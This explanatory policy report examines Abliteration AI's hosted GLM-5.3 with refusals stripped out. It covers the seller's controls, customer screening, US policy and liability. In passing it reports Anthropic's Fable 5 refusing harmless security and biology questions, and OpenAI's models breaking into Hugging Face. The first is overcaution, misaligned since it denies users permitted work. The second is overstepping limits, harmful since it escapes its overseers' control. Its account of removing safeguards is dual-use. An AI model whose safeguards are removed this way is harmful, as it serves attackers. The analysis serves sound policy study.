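Abliteration AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells answers from altered models. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the safeguards removed, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company advertises the model for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" (red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It runs the model on its own service and doesn't offer the altered weights for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From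 AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

The company claims on its website that the original model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". FitzGerald and colleagues found uneven losses in other altered models, so customers have reason to test the company's version on the work they need it for.

Selling access removes the hardware barrier, because a customer of Abliteration AI needs only a web browser. But a seller has more control than a download site. Hugging Face can see that an account downloaded a file, but not what happens afterwards. Every request to a seller passes through computers the seller manages, so it can check who customers are, filter and record their questions, and close their accounts.

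Abliteration AI uses only part of this control. Its *Zero Retention* and *Trust Center* pages date from January 2026, before it offered GLM-5.3, so its practice may have changed. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarises more recent reporting.

| Control | What the company has said or done |
|---|---|
| Checking identity | No robust identity verification yet, according to SC Media |
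| Refusing some content | No text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, it told Gizmodo; it is also working on preventing violence |
| Filtering requests | An optional layer in which customers set their own rules |
| Keeping logs | No prompts or answers by default; it keeps the time and size of each request, error codes and billing records |
| Spotting abuse | Limits on the rate of requests, and automatic detection of unusual activity |

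The optional filter protects a business customer from its own employees or users, but it does little to protect the public from that customer, which can leave the filter off.

The missing logs matter most after a crime. If the police trace an attack to an account, the company could tell them how many requests the account sent around that time and who paid for them, but not whether the user asked for ransomware or a summary of a security manual. Detecting unusual activity from numbers alone has a similar weakness, since a professional tester and a criminal may both send many requests at night. A seller that keeps no logs could still filter each request as it arrives.

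There is a market for altered models among defenders. The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". SC Media reports that some security firms find altered models useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had also complained that it refused harmless questions about security and biology. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares altered models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm.

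In October the company launched a cheaper version of its model. Wright (2026) reported the launch in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. The lower price lets more people use the model while many site owners are still installing a fix, though the timing doesn't show that anyone used it against those sites.

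### Would screening customers work?

Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that duties should "follow the supply chain". He singles out inference providers, the companies that run models for others, because they are well placed to check customers who use altered models at scale.

How much a check prevents depends on what rejected customers do next. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account and 100 of them intend harm. A check that rejects 80% of those 100, and 5% of everyone else, turns away

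0.80 × 100 = 80 people who intend harm

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 honest applicants

That is about six honest applicants for each harmful one. If 60 of the 80 then find an equivalent model elsewhere, the check has stopped only 20 of them.

These invented numbers illustrate why screening makes more sense for large models. Almost anyone a seller rejects can run an altered model with 8 billion weights on a laptop. Far fewer can run GLM-5.3 themselves, so rejection from a hosted version is a bigger setback. A law could therefore require identity checks only for models above a certain level of dangerous capability, which would also spare small services that host models for fiction.

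Honest applicants who fail a check would often be people without an institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers, students and volunteers who maintain free software. A seller could reduce this harm by accepting references or a record of past work as alternatives to an employer's address.

Compulsory logs would also create a security risk. A security tester's prompts may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, so a store of them would be a valuable target for thieves. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines during its breach partly to keep such data inside the company. Requiring sellers to keep only the requests their filters flag, and only for a few months, would give investigators less evidence but also leave less to steal.

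Some sellers would ignore any such rule. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that its sellers advertise underground. Hadley also worries that someone could run a powerful altered model from a country that allows it and open it to anyone with an account. A duty on lawful sellers can't stop these services, though it would prevent a company subject to US law from openly offering the same thing to anonymous customers.

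Large models still need rented or expensive computers, and sellers need a way to get paid. A company that rents out whole servers may not know which model its customer runs, so it is a less reliable place to enforce rules than the seller. Payment companies have proved effective in Civitai's case, and the *Trust Center* page lists Stripe as Abliteration AI's payment processor. Even without a new law, Stripe could make that business much harder to run. But a payment company cannot easily tell a security tester from a thief, and customers who lose a service have little chance to object.

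### US federal policy

No federal law specifically requires US sellers of altered models to screen their customers. Ordinary laws on fraud and hacking still apply, but they don't set safety rules for the models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore slightly overstated the problem when he complained, after Abliteration AI's launch, that US companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation".

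The government has focused mainly on testing models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary review framework by 1 August, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. The order also required a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and for deciding which ones count as a "covered frontier model". The administration introduced the framework in August. It lets the largest US developers give the government new models to check before release. Gizmodo reports that the details of the check are not public and that all open-source models are exempt.

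The exemption spares small developers and academic groups from a federal review. But it focuses review on the wrong models for preventing misuse, because open models are the ones nobody can recall if testers find a problem after release.

Government testers have examined open models anyway. The US and UK institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. This was possible because Moonshot had first offered the model as a service. The institutes could warn the public but had no power to delay the release.

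Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that President Trump and technology leaders signed a document at the White House on 29 September committing AI companies to "self-police". Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". Such a promise would do little to restrain a start-up whose main selling point is that its models don't refuse requests. Wright also argues that worries about open weights are at least as much about winning the AI race at home as about safety. Companies that sell closed models would benefit from less competition if open ones became harder to publish.

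In late April, NCITE, a counterterrorism research group that the Department of Homeland Security supports, demonstrated altered models to members of the House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market" and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction. WYSU points out that the models and tools are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Congress can regulate two well-known companies far more easily than a hidden market. A demonstration of this kind can show that a model complies with harmful requests, but not that its answers make people more capable of causing harm than they already were.

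Congress has three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, describes them as follows:

| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

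Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

A regulator's power to block an open-weight model is most useful before the weights are published. But a US regulator can't stop Z.AI and Moonshot from publishing, because they are in China. It could at most restrict American companies that host or sell their models, so the law's effect on models like GLM-5.3 would depend on how it treated hosts and sellers.

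The liability provision fits an accident, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, better than it fits misuse. A customer who asks an altered model for ransomware and gets it got what they intended. The original developer may not have intended that result, but someone else removed the model's refusals. A law meant to cover such cases would need to state whether a person who alters a model counts as its developer.

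### Penalties for users, and who pays the victims

Fraud and breaking into a computer are already crimes, whether or not the person used an altered model. Finding the offender is difficult because investigators usually need a suspect before they can look for any logs the seller kept or seize a private computer that may still hold the conversations.

Governments could instead ban people from having a model whose refusals have been removed. This would let the police act before an attack, but they would have to search private computers to enforce the ban, and most of the people they found might have done nothing harmful. People planning serious violence would have little reason to obey it. The Swiss court researchers would need an exemption, as would soldiers, security testers and academics. US courts have treated source code as speech in some cases, and a ban on possessing weights would probably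 be challenged on the same grounds.

Longer sentences for offenders who used an altered model would be easier to enforce but hard to justify, because a fraud victim loses the same amount whether the scammer used an altered Llama, an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

Businesses can set rules for their own staff. Akerman advises clients to check whether employees use unapproved tools that contain modified models, and whether contracts with suppliers address the risk. These checks mainly protect a company from installing an altered model by accident.

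Victims may struggle to get compensation from an offender who is abroad or has no money, so they might sue the host or the original developer instead. A host in the United States has a strong defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The original developer can argue that someone else removed the safeguards, although a court might find that this was easy to foresee.

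A seller such as Abliteration AI is more exposed to liability. Its own model generates the answers, so the company can't as easily describe them as somebody else's content. It also knowingly removed the model's refusals and charged for the result. A victim would still have to show that an answer contributed to the crime, which may be impossible if the seller kept no record of that answer. Courts have not settled most of these questions.

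Lawmakers could use liability to encourage screening without prescribing every detail. A seller could have a defence if it had checked its customers, filtered the most dangerous requests and acted on warnings, while one that had done none of this would be held liable more often. Even so, small sellers might struggle to afford insurance, and some would stop serving security researchers to avoid the risk. Limiting the rule to serious physical harm and major cyberattacks would reduce these problems and leave a service that hosts altered models for adult fiction largely unaffected.
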